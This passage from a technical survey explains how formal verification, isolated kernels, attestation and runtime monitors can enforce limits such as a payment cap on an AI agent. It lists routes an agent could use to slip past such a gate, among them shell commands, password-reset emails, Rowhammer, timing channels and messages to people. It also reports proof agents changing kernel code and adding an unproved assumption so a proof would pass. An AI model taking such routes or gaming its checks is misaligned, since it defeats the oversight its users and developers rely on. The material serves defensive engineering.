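| Proof-Carrying Contracts | The agent or a separate prover, for every action | A proof checker checks a new proof before each action | The contract, the models of the tools, the checker and the Airlock |
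| Alignment Contracts | The researchers, once for all contracts | Lean has checked the theorem, and the gate tests five conditions before each action | The contract, the gate's code and the software that describes each action |
| VeriGuard | An automatic verifier, for each policy | The verifier checks the policy's code in advance, and a monitor applies it to each action | The verifier, the contracts it checks against and the language model that supplies the inputs |

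All four also depend on complete mediation, the condition that the agent has no route around the check.

A fixed gate is the better choice for the payments assistant's cap. Checking the cap takes one addition and one comparison, so a new proof for every payment would add delay and more software to trust without making the cap stronger. Of the two designs with fixed gates, containment verification proves more, because it covers the program's operating logic and produces working code from the verified source. David and colleagues' theorem covers a mathematical description of the gate, so a developer still has to show that the real gate matches it. Proof-Carrying Contracts suits agreements between parties who don't trust each other, especially when one side has to prove that it has finished a job before it is paid.

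### When the agent can run any command

Suppose a developer gives the payments assistant one more action, run(*command*), which passes any text to the computer's command shell. The proof of the cap still works, because it concerns only pay events. But a single command could log in to the bank's website and transfer 5,000 euros. In the formal model, this would be a permitted run event, and the recorded total would stay the same. Moon and Varshney warn that a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning the proof can guarantee no more than the shell does.

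Under the arbitrary-output assumption, the command can be any text, and therefore any program. David and colleagues show that no procedure can determine, for every tool, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden effect. The reason is the same as for the assistant's invoice-sorting script. The gate therefore cannot always work out in advance whether a command will make a payment.

A shell causes a different problem for Proof-Carrying Contracts. To be accurate, a model of the shell would have to include every effect a command could have. If the model didn't distinguish between commands, the possible effects of every command would include a forbidden payment, so the agent could never prove a command safe and the Airlock would refuse them all. If the model left payments out, the agent could find proofs easily, but the assumption that the model includes everything the tool can do would be false.

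Developers can avoid this by replacing the shell with narrow actions, such as "sort the invoices in this folder", whose possible effects they can list. Some agents need a shell, and for these a gate can monitor each command's effects as they occur, as Tether does. However, David and colleagues note that a gate in the operating system can detect which server a program contacts but cannot read the contents of an encrypted web request. It could detect a connection to the bank but not the amount of a transfer. To enforce the cap, it would have to block all contact between the shell and the bank, so that payments could go only through the pay action.

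## Closing every other route to the outside world

Every proof about a gate depends on complete mediation, which means that no protected effect may happen without passing the gate. For the cap, each payment the bank makes must match a request that the gate allowed, with the same recipient, amount and day, and no two payments may match the same request. The day's payments to the plumber then can't exceed the total that the gate allowed, which the proof limits to 1,000 euros. The rule against double matches is needed because connections fail. If the gate's software gets no answer to a 600-euro instruction and sends it again, a bank that treats the repeat as new will pay 1,200 euros in total. Giving each payment a unique number lets the bank recognise the repeat.

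Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, treat complete mediation as a property of the whole installation that no decision by the gate can establish. Their gate issues a single-use permission for one exact transfer. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same permission arrived together, and exactly one succeeded. As they acknowledge, this doesn't show that money can't move without a permission. Showing that requires finding and closing every other way for money to leave.

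### The assistant's other routes

| Route | How the assistant could use it | How the developer can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Connect directly to the bank or to an outside mail server | Block every connection from the assistant's machine except the one to the gate |
| Files | Edit the policy or the payment record, or leave a document in a folder that another program uploads | Keep the gate's files where the assistant can't reach them, and give the assistant a folder that no other program reads |
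| Stored credentials | Use a password, an access key or a browser that is still logged in | Store credentials only with the gate, which adds them to a request after allowing it |
| Other programs | Ask a calendar, a browser or another agent to send something | Remove these programs, or put their effects behind the gate too |
| Administrative interfaces | Raise the cap, approve a recipient or switch off the gate | Accept changes only from a separate device, with a login that the assistant can't use |

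Credentials matter most for the cap, because a bank will usually accept a payment from anyone who presents the right credentials. If only the gate has them, an open network connection is not enough to make a payment, although it would still break the folder rule.

Keeping the password from the assistant may not be enough, because the assistant reads the user's email. It could ask the bank for a password reset, open the emailed link and choose a new password. To close this route, either the bank has to require something outside the mailbox for a reset, such as a code from the user's phone, or the gate has to withhold reset emails from the assistant.

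Blocking every connection and then permitting a few is safer than listing forbidden destinations, because nobody can list every server that might forward a message. The developer should also try each route from inside the assistant's machine to check that it is blocked. The network in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises was open by mistake, and trying to load one outside website would have revealed the problem.

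### Capabilities

Most operating systems decide whether a program may open a file by checking which user is running the program. The program therefore always has all of its user's permissions, even for tasks that need almost none of them. An attacker can get a program with many permissions to misuse them, which security engineers call a *confused deputy* attack.

Suppose a report-writing service on the gate's machine is allowed to write to any file there, and saves each report under a name the requester chooses. The assistant asks for a report with the same name as the day's payment record. The operating system checks the service's permissions and lets it overwrite the record, so the gate loses its running total.

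A *capability* is an unforgeable token that identifies one object and carries the right to use it in certain ways. A program without a capability for a file can't use that file, no matter who runs the program. In the example, the assistant would have to give the service a capability for the file where the report should be written. The assistant has no capability for the payment record, so the attack fails.

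*seL4* (Heiser, 2026) describes how an operating system built on capabilities works. Its *kernel*, the part with full control of the hardware, keeps the capabilities in its own memory, where other programs can't alter them. A program can give another program a copy of a capability with the same rights or fewer. The owner can revoke a capability at any time, which also cancels the copies made from it.

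The payments assistant's program could have only one capability for reaching the outside world, the right to send requests to the gate. The gate's program would have the capabilities for the network and the payment record. When the user revokes access, the system cancels the assistant's capability, so it can make no more requests. The gate would still have to delete any emails waiting in its queue. The developer must also check which programs could pass capabilities to the assistant, as in the take-grant model.

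### seL4: a kernel with a proof

Capabilities are only as reliable as the kernel that enforces them. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. He estimates that Linux has about ten critical exploits a year.

seL4 is a *microkernel*, a kernel that leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. In 2009, it became the first kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code matches its specification. The original proof took 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of C, and 11 person-years of work. That figure leaves out tools that other projects could reuse, which may be why Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, give a figure of about 20.

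The main proof is a refinement proof, the method that Moon and Varshney use for agent programs. It shows that the C code does only what the specification permits. For some versions of seL4, a separate check shows that the compiled machine code matches the C, so users don't have to trust the compiler. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists three further results about security:

- **Integrity:** a program can't change data without authorisation.
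- **Confidentiality:** a program can't learn other programs' information without authorisation.
- **Availability:** a program can't interfere with other programs' access to resources.

These results assume that the developer has set up the system properly. For integrity, programs meant to be isolated must not have write access to each other. If a developer gives the assistant a capability to write to the gate's memory, seL4 will let the assistant overwrite the policy, and the theorem will still be true. Confidentiality holds only between groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a schedule, not between programs in the same group.

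The proofs cover a kernel running on one processor core. They assume that the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code are correct, and they do not rule out leaks through timing.

According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in seL4's verified code since 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs left out, including start-up code. This is the project's own account, but the contrast is informative because both kinds of code belong to the same kernel. AI systems now find flaws in unverified isolation software too, and the Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting issues in parts of seL4 that the proofs don't cover.

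Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification work, reports that it finished two of the missing proofs this year. The dates for unfinished work come from the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* and other project documents.

| Proof | State |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality on 64-bit Arm processors | Finished in August 2026 |
| Functional correctness of the real-time version, on RISC-V processors | Finished in June 2026 |
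| The same for 64-bit Arm | Under way |
| Several cores, each running its own copy of the kernel | Due in the third quarter of 2028 |
| No leaks through timing | Under way |

The real-time version lets a developer limit each program's share of processor time, for example to 2 microseconds in every 10. For the payments assistant, this could prevent the model's software from keeping the processor so busy that the gate is slow to act on a revocation. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), work on proving this version correct uncovered a number of the issues fixed in that release.

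An agent's software usually needs far more than seL4 provides. Developers can run the software on Linux inside a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that seL4 isolates from everything else. The gate can then be a small program outside the virtual machine. A flaw in Linux might give the assistant full control of its virtual machine, but not of the gate.

### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Cloud companies run many customers' virtual machines on the same physical computer, using software called a *hypervisor* to keep them apart. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component of Amazon's hypervisor that controls all access to the virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices. The rest of the hypervisor must go through this component, so a bug elsewhere should not expose a customer's data. Amazon's operators can use only authenticated and audited administrative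 interfaces, which give no access to what customers are running.

In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced about 260,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report that the total had grown to about 330,000 by 2026. They prove functional correctness and two security properties, which they define more narrowly than the terms' everyday meanings.

*Confidentiality* here is a form of noninterference. If two states of the computer look the same to an observer, they must still look the same after the same operation, except for information the rules allow a virtual machine to release. *Integrity* means that an operation on one virtual machine doesn't affect the private state of another.

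So far, the proof covers the main operations for creating, running and shutting down virtual machines, but only some of the code that handles errors and interruptions. Chong and colleagues plan to extend it to the code that manages certain devices and the virtual interrupt controller. The component is written in Rust, and the proof assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

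For the payments assistant, the developer could put the model's software in one virtual machine and the gate in another. The proved properties would help keep the assistant from reading the gate's bank key or changing its running total. They would not stop the assistant's virtual machine from connecting to the internet, because isolating virtual machines from each other doesn't limit what each one sends out. Blocking those connections depends on network settings, which the customer has to get right.

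### xv6: a kernel verified with AI agents

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe verifying the kernel of xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. The verification took 102 days with the help of Claude Code agents. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines.

The xv6 proof goes further than seL4's in some respects. It covers several cores running at once, interruptions at any moment, a disk that writes directly to memory, and power failures. Kaashoek and Zeldovich note that seL4's proof assumes some of the hardware's handling of memory and leaves out devices that access memory directly. The xv6 proof also starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't depend on trusting the compiler.

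The proof also covers programs that nobody has verified. It assumes that an ordinary program's memory and registers can contain anything, so the processor might carry out any instruction next. This is the arbitrary-output assumption applied to machine instructions instead of a model's requests. Whatever the instruction is, either the program continues within its own memory or the processor hands control to the kernel at a fixed entry point. By induction, no program can corrupt the kernel, however long it runs.

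Kaashoek and Zeldovich also added a sandbox that stops a program from opening files, creating or deleting them, or stopping other programs. The program can still use any file or device that was open when it started. If it can still write to the screen, it could display a fake prompt, so the theorem does not cover what appears on the screen until the next restart. This is a reason to ask for the user's approval of the payments assistant's actions on a separate device, where a confined program could not imitate the approval window.

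The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in a text-search program. One bug let the processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program after a new one had started. Testing missed another bug because developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator, which started with a setting turned on that the official processor specification leaves off.

The proof doesn't include noninterference, so it doesn't rule out the kernel passing one program's data to another. It also doesn't show that the system ever responds, since a system that printed nothing would satisfy the theorem too. An assistant running on such a kernel couldn't corrupt the kernel's records, but the proof wouldn't rule out the assistant learning the bank key. If the assistant learned the key and had some connection to the bank, it could pay without going through the gate.

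### What AI changes about the cost of proof

Lines of proof and human effort used to grow together, but the two kernel proofs show how far they have separated:

| | seL4, original proof | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,500 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Proof per line of code | About 24 lines | About 240 lines |
| Human time | 11 person-years | Two researchers over 102 days |

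Two people working all 102 days would have put in 204 person-days, less than a person-year. So the xv6 proof took less than a tenth of the human time, though it has ten times as many lines per line of code. The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words, and spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers.

The comparison is rough because the seL4 team had to develop methods that later projects could learn from, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich had already verified several file systems. Line count is also a poor measure of difficulty. The xv6 total includes proofs about user programs and 331,166 lines generated by tools. The agents also spelled out many steps that a person would leave to a general search procedure, because the longer version is faster to check. When an agent later translated the whole proof into Lean, the Lean version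 was about half as long.

Maintaining a proof may matter as much as writing it, since developers keep changing their software. Any change to xv6 moves instructions around in the compiled kernel, which breaks proofs throughout the project. The researchers updated the proof for 26 new versions of the code. A typical update took two prompts and 35 minutes of the agents' time, and the slowest took about 12 hours.

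Other projects suggest that xv6 is not a special case. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the size of the result. If proofs take less work, verification of the payments assistant could extend from the few lines that check the cap to the surrounding mail and network software.

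Zhang and colleagues studied the narrower task of proving a theorem that someone has already stated. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a company's own computers, and it proved 51.67% of 660 test theorems from seL4. The previous best result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues also gave their model relevant definitions and previously proved facts, which seL4's engineers had worked out over many years. The researchers kept the test theorems out of their own training data, but the model they started from may have been trained on seL4's public proofs.

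People still had to do most of the design work for xv6. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the agents poor at choosing concepts that make a proof manageable. In the file-system proof, they kept reasoning about individual bytes on the disk until the researchers made them define files and directories. They also needed help working out which part of the kernel controlled which data when several cores were running. Several times, an agent kept producing material for days without getting closer to a proof, and the researchers had to discard the material and state the goal more precisely.

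Agents can also make a proof succeed by changing what it proves. One missed a bug in the xv6 kernel, then altered the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get past it. In another case, a theorem about recovery from power failures assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, which made the theorem worthless. An agent had recorded this problem in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full, and they learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished. A proof checker can't detect this kind of mistake, because the proof itself is valid.

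Someone therefore has to read the final theorem and every definition it depends on. For the theorem about what xv6 displays on its screen, those definitions take up 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 lines for the official model of the processor. That is less than 2% of the whole project, but still a lot to read.

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, divides the work in much the same way. In five weeks, one researcher directed a small group of AI agents that built and verified a chain from application software down to a processor design. No person reviewed the proofs. The researcher focused on the statements, the designs and decisions about disputed points.

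### Hardware faults

Proofs about software assume that the processor and memory behave as specified. Heiser warns that a proof guarantees nothing if the hardware has bugs or if someone can make it malfunction, for example with radiation or by running it too fast. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells change, even though the program has no permission to write there.

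A single changed bit can defeat the payment cap. The gate stores the limit of 1,000 euros as 100,000 cents. If the bit worth 2<sup>20</sup> changes from 0 to 1, the limit rises by 1,048,576 cents to about 11,486 euros. The gate's code is still correct, but it compares each total with the wrong limit.

Error-correcting memory makes flipped bits much less likely to matter, though it can't correct every combination of them. Running the gate on a separate computer protects better against Rowhammer, because the assistant's programs then have no memory cells next to the gate's.

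Engineers can also test whether a mathematical model of the hardware matches real machines. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small test programs on an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated processor, and compared the results with their model. They found 35 discrepancies, some of them harmless. The most serious was that their model of the disk carried out requests in order, while the emulator's disk could reorder them. They corrected the model and repaired the proof, but tests like these can't rule out further discrepancies.

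### Timing channels

Programs that can't read each other's memory may still affect each other's speed. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a *cache*, which programs often share. If the gate loads data into the cache, it may push out some of the assistant's data, and the assistant's next read of that data will take slightly longer. By timing many reads, the assistant may be able to work out which parts of memory the gate has used, which in some cases reveals a secret key.

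The standard description of a processor specifies the result of each instruction but not how long it takes, so a proof based on it can't rule out information leaks through timing. Researchers at UNSW Sydney are working on *time protection*, which would prevent these leaks between programs. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) shows that the proofs were still in progress in June.

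Dividing time into fixed slots closes one timing channel, because a program can't signal anything by finishing early if the next one always starts at the same moment. Until this year, seL4's confidentiality proof required a single schedule that didn't change while the system ran. Proofcraft has since added and verified a way to switch between several prepared schedules, such as a slower one for start-up and a faster one for normal work. Fixed slots don't close every timing channel, because the programs still share a cache.

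Timing channels can carry confidential data to another program, so they threaten the folder rule directly. They can't move money by themselves, so they threaten the cap only if they reveal the bank key. Running the gate and the assistant on separate computers keeps them from sharing a cache, but the assistant can still time the gate's replies.

### Remote attestation

Even if the developer has verified the gate and closed every other route, the bank sees only messages arriving over a network. They could come from the verified gate, from a modified copy or from the assistant itself. *Remote attestation* lets an outsider check what software a computer is running. A typical version works like this:

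1. As the gate's computer starts, it calculates a *hash* of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short number that acts as a fingerprint, and a security chip records it.
2. The bank sends the computer a new random number.
3. The chip signs the recorded hashes and the random number with a private key that software can't read.
4. The bank verifies the signature using a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, and compares the hashes with those of the gate it has approved.

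The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old answer. The signed answer must also identify the encrypted connection that will carry the payments. Otherwise, the assistant could forward the bank's question to a genuine gate, return the gate's answer and then send its own payment.

If the bank accepts payments only over connections that pass this check, a stolen password is no longer enough to bypass the gate. An ordinary bank may not offer this check, but a company could get much the same protection by running its own payment server. That server would be the only machine with the credentials for the bank account, and it would accept requests only from an attested gate.

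A matching hash identifies software but doesn't show that it is correct, so attestation can supplement a proof but not replace it. The hashes must also cover the policy, because the same gate program could run with a cap of 1,000 euros or one million. The chip records the software as it loads, so an attacker who alters the gate while it is running may leave the hashes unchanged. The bank has to trust the manufacturer to build the chip properly and keep its own signing keys secret.

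Attestation covers only the computer that the bank checks. If the bank also accepts transfers through its website from anyone with the right password, the assistant can bypass an attested gate as easily as an unattested one.

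## From permitted actions to safety in the world

People care about the consequences of a system's commands, but a gate controls only the commands. The payments assistant's user doesn't want the plumber to receive more than 1,000 euros in a day, while the gate can only limit the instructions sent to the bank. Proving that this limit also caps what the plumber receives requires a *world model*, a mathematical description of how actions change the world. For the payment cap, the model might include the assumption that the bank carries out each instruction at most once and for the amount given. If that assumption is false, the plumber can receive too much money even when the gate works correctly.

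Engineers have connected permitted actions to safety most precisely for machines that move, because a few laws of motion and some measurable limits describe most of what matters.

### A rule for braking

A car with speed *v* and deceleration *b* needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. A self-driving car travelling towards a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s every second, therefore needs 400/10 = 40 m.

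The car needs a little more room than that, because its software makes decisions only at intervals. Suppose it makes one every 0.1 seconds, and the car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². If the software chooses to accelerate, the car travels up to 2.01 m before the next decision and reaches 20.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes about 40.8 m. The software may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 42.8 m away, and otherwise it must brake. In general, with acceleration *A* and a cycle of *ε* seconds, the safe distance is

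*v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *εv*)

The proof is an induction, like the proof of the payment cap. Its invariant is that the obstacle is never closer than the distance the car needs to stop. If the car accelerates, the obstacle was at least 42.8 m away at the start of the cycle, so it is at least 40.8 m away at the end, which is enough room to stop from the new speed. When the car brakes, the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. The car can therefore always stop in time, no matter which software decides when to accelerate.

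*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves rules of this kind for robots that steer as well as brake. The proofs cover both the software's decisions and the robot's physical motion, and allow for limited errors in sensors and motors. A robot that never moved would also be safe, so the paper separately proves that a safe robot can still reach its destination under stated conditions.

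Moving obstacles make it harder to define safety, since a robot standing in a corner can't stop someone from driving into it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore use *passive safety*, meaning the robot is at rest whenever a collision happens. This requires a limit on how fast obstacles can move. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) increases the safe distance by how far an obstacle could travel while the robot stops. The car takes about 4.1 seconds to stop, and a cyclist approaching at 5 m/s could cover 20.7 m in that time, so the safe distance rises to about 63.5 m.

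On a wet road, a car might brake at only 3 m/s², so stopping from 20 m/s would take 66.7 m. A car that followed the dry-road rule and began to brake 42.8 m from a stationary obstacle would hit it at about 12 m/s (43 km/h). The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes braking of 5 m/s².

Mitsch and colleagues use symbols instead of fixed values, so a developer can set braking to 3 m/s² in the same theorem without a new proof. The safe distance becomes 70 m, which is 27 m more than the car needs on a dry road. With braking of 1 m/s², as might happen on ice, it would be about 206 m. A cautious enough assumption makes the distance safe on every road, but the car might then be unable to drive in traffic.

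### Putting the rule around a learned controller

A neural network might steer the car and choose its route, which the braking rule doesn't do. The *Simplex architecture* is a way to use such a network without verifying it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes three parts: an advanced controller that does the work, a simple baseline controller that can keep the system safe, and a decision module that switches between them. The decision module relies on a set of *recoverable* states, from any of which the baseline controller can keep the system within the set forever.

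The car's baseline controller applies full braking. A state is recoverable if the car has room to stop, and the decision module switches to full braking when one more cycle of acceleration could use up that room. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes Simplex for controllers built with current AI models, notes that the baseline controller doesn't have to do the same job as the main controller. Full braking can't get the car to its destination, but it is simple enough to verify.

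The US Air Force uses a design of this kind on its F-16 fighters. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) as an example of a backup controller. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes over from the pilot and performs a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards. The pilot is the unverified controller in this design, and may be unconscious from the forces of a turn.

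The Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that tests covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below about 0.18% with 95% confidence, if the recoveries were independent and resembled real emergencies. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the totals at 13 and 12. Both organisations have an interest in the system's success, and a count of rescues doesn't show how often it failed to prevent a crash. But the record is good evidence that a simple backup can prevent deaths without predicting what the main controller will do.

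Some useful backup controllers are too complicated to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced the advance proof with checks made while the system runs. These checks don't require knowing how the main or backup controller works. In one case study, neural networks flying groups of F-16s occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions between the aircraft. The proof still depends on a model of how the aircraft respond.

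A *shield* applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Without protection, a car might have to crash many times to learn that crashing is bad. To build a shield, a developer can start with a list of crash states, add any state in which every available action could lead to a state already on the list, and repeat until the list stops growing. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a state on the list. In the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), shielded agents always did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases learned better.

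The main drawback the paper names is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. The paper argues that this is unavoidable whenever the right action depends on the surroundings. For example, a shield that assumed a dry road would let the car learn to drive too close.

### Checking that the world still fits the model

According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a safety proof applies to a real machine only to the extent that the model used in the proof is adequate. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives a monitor from the verified model, along with a proof that the monitor is correct. The monitor tests the model against measurements while the machine runs.

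*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which verifies a set of safety rules for self-driving cars, sets out the logic. The offline proof has the form

*A* → [*α*]*P*

which means that from any state satisfying *A*, every state the model *α* can reach satisfies *P*. At runtime, the monitor takes two measured states, one before a step and one after, and checks whether *α* could have led from the first to the second. If so, the second state satisfies *P*, because the proof covers every such step.

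Suppose the car on the wet road brakes fully from 20 m/s. According to the model, its speed should be at most 19.5 m/s after 0.1 seconds, but the sensors measure 19.7. The monitor detects the mismatch after one cycle. By then the obstacle is about 40.8 m away, but the car needs about 64.7 m to stop.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that monitors can detect such violations at the earliest possible moment, when a fallback could still recover in the model. But on the wet road, the real car's fallback uses the same weak brakes, so it can't recover. The car has to test its brakes before it depends on them, for example by braking briefly when rain starts.

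### Connecting the payment record to real money

For the payments assistant, refusing a request is the equivalent of braking. Refusing is much easier than braking because an account, unlike a moving car, usually stays as it is when nobody sends an instruction. Making sure that the gate's record matches the real account is harder.

Ciliberto and colleagues split this task into two conditions. Their Proof-Carrying Contracts require the agent to prove that each call respects an agreed contract. Let *w* be the actual state of the world and *s* the recorded state, and let *ρ*(*w*, *s*) mean that *s* is a valid description of *w*. For the payment cap, it could mean that each recipient's recorded total is at least the money they have received today plus any they will still receive from payments in progress. A recorded total that is too high is still valid, because the error can only block payments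 that the cap would allow.

- **Fidelity:** if *s* is a valid description of *w* before an operation, it stays valid throughout the operation, including any changes that come from outside.
- **Adequacy:** if *s* is a valid description of *w* and *s* satisfies the contract, then *w* is safe.

Fidelity ensures that the money paid is at most the recorded total, and the proof about the gate shows that the recorded total is at most 1,000 euros. So the plumber gets at most 1,000 euros. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the same step works for any contract, as long as the agent cannot act outside the gate.

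Fidelity fails if the bank pays the same instruction twice, and it can also fail because a record goes out of date. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Its record of a share price is valid if the market-data service reported that price at that time, even if the price has changed since, so a rule about the current price can't rely on it. Similarly, "the balance is 5,000 euros" stops being true when the user spends the money, even though "the balance was 5,000 euros at 10:00" remains true.

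Adequacy can fail even when every record is correct. For example, the contract might limit payments to each bank account when the user meant to limit payments to each person. The plumber could then get 600 euros in each of two accounts.

Nobody can prove how a bank behaves by analyzing the gate's code, so the developer has to rely on the bank's documentation, its contractual commitments and tests. A program could also compare the gate's record with the bank statement and stop all payments if the statement shows more than the gate recorded. This check would detect the first error only after it happened, but it could prevent a second.

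### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result

Even with an accurate record, a policy that checks each action separately can permit a harmful combination. Suppose the assistant may move files in the user's online storage and may share any folder except the confidential one with a supplier. On Monday it moves the budget from the confidential folder to one called "Kitchen". On Tuesday it shares "Kitchen" with a supplier. Neither action breaks the policy and no email leaves the account, but the supplier can now open the budget.

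The gate can prevent this by checking the state that an action would produce. Let *R*(*f*) be the set of people who can open file *f*. The rule is that for every confidential file, *R*(*f*) contains only approved people. Moving a file gives it the readers of its new folder, and sharing a folder adds a reader to every file inside. The gate allows Monday's move because only the user can open "Kitchen", but it blocks Tuesday's sharing because that would add the supplier to *R*(budget). If the assistant had shared the folder first, the gate would have blocked the move.

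Ciliberto and colleagues give a general reason to write rules about results. It is easy to say that a car must not crash, but much harder to list in advance every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering would lead to a crash. Software can work out which actions to block by combining the rule with a model of each action's effects.

The model has to include what others can do. If a colleague can share "Kitchen" at any time without passing the gate, the budget is already at risk after Monday's move. To guarantee the rule, the gate would have to block moves into any folder the colleague controls. The same applies to a second agent with its own gate, unless the two gates share their records.

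### When a person completes the action

An agent can also affect the world through people. Suppose the plumber has already received 1,000 euros today, and the assistant emails the user's accountant, asking them to pay the plumber another 4,000 euros immediately. The gate allows the email because the accountant is an approved recipient. The accountant makes the transfer, bringing the plumber's total for the day to 5,000 euros.

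The formal cap limits only the assistant's own payments, so the assistant hasn't broken it. If the user wanted to limit everything that leaves the account, the accountant's transfers must also pass the gate, or the bank must apply the limit to the account. Either change closes this route without anyone having to predict what the accountant will do, but neither prevents the accountant from paying the plumber from a different account.

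To prevent that as well, the world model would have to describe how the accountant responds to messages. If a developer cautiously assumes that a person might do anything after reading one, any email could lead to a forbidden payment, and the gate would have to block them all, just as a cautious model of an unrestricted command shell rules out every command. The developer could instead assume that the accountant checks each request with the user. The gate could then allow the emails, but a convincing false message might make the accountant skip the check.

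Nora Ammann, who works on mathematical guarantees for AI, accepts that such methods are poorly suited to problems that depend on what individual people do (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). Large groups can be more predictable. An electricity company can forecast a city's demand without knowing when any one household will boil a kettle.

Ammann also discusses stopping an AI system from hiding messages in its answers by requiring a proof that each answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. This could work for a list of today's invoices in numerical order, which has only one correct form, but not for the email to the accountant, because there are many acceptable ways to explain why a bill is urgent.

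### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for extending these methods to advanced AI comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They define a family of approaches with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
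- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The braking proof fits this pattern, with the laws of motion as the world model, "no collision" as the specification and a theorem prover as the verifier. The definition also sets the demanding condition that the world model should cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification. Where possible, the model should *overapproximate* them, that is, allow for more than can really happen.

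The guarantee may be a proof that a violation is impossible, an upper limit on its probability, or, in the weakest form, an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable only as the computation continues. The world model can combine uncertainties that have known probabilities with others that don't. For the car, a sensor might have a known failure rate, while the road's grip lies somewhere in a range with no agreed probabilities. A verifier could then find an upper limit on the collision probability that holds for every level of grip in the range.

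Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in highly capable systems. They compare the problem with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later helped bring failures below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for using models, but AI developers may have to guard against a system that searches for weaknesses, which a load on a bridge doesn't do.

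They also point out that a self-driving car's test results could stop being valid if human drivers got used to such cars and became more aggressive around them. The same change could undermine a proof, since a world model based on the drivers' old behaviour would no longer describe the traffic.

### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on this approach since 2024, through a programme first directed by David Dalrymple, the paper's first author. According to Ammann's updated plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

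ARIA has since cancelled a plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems, though existing projects continue. Ammann, now the director, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

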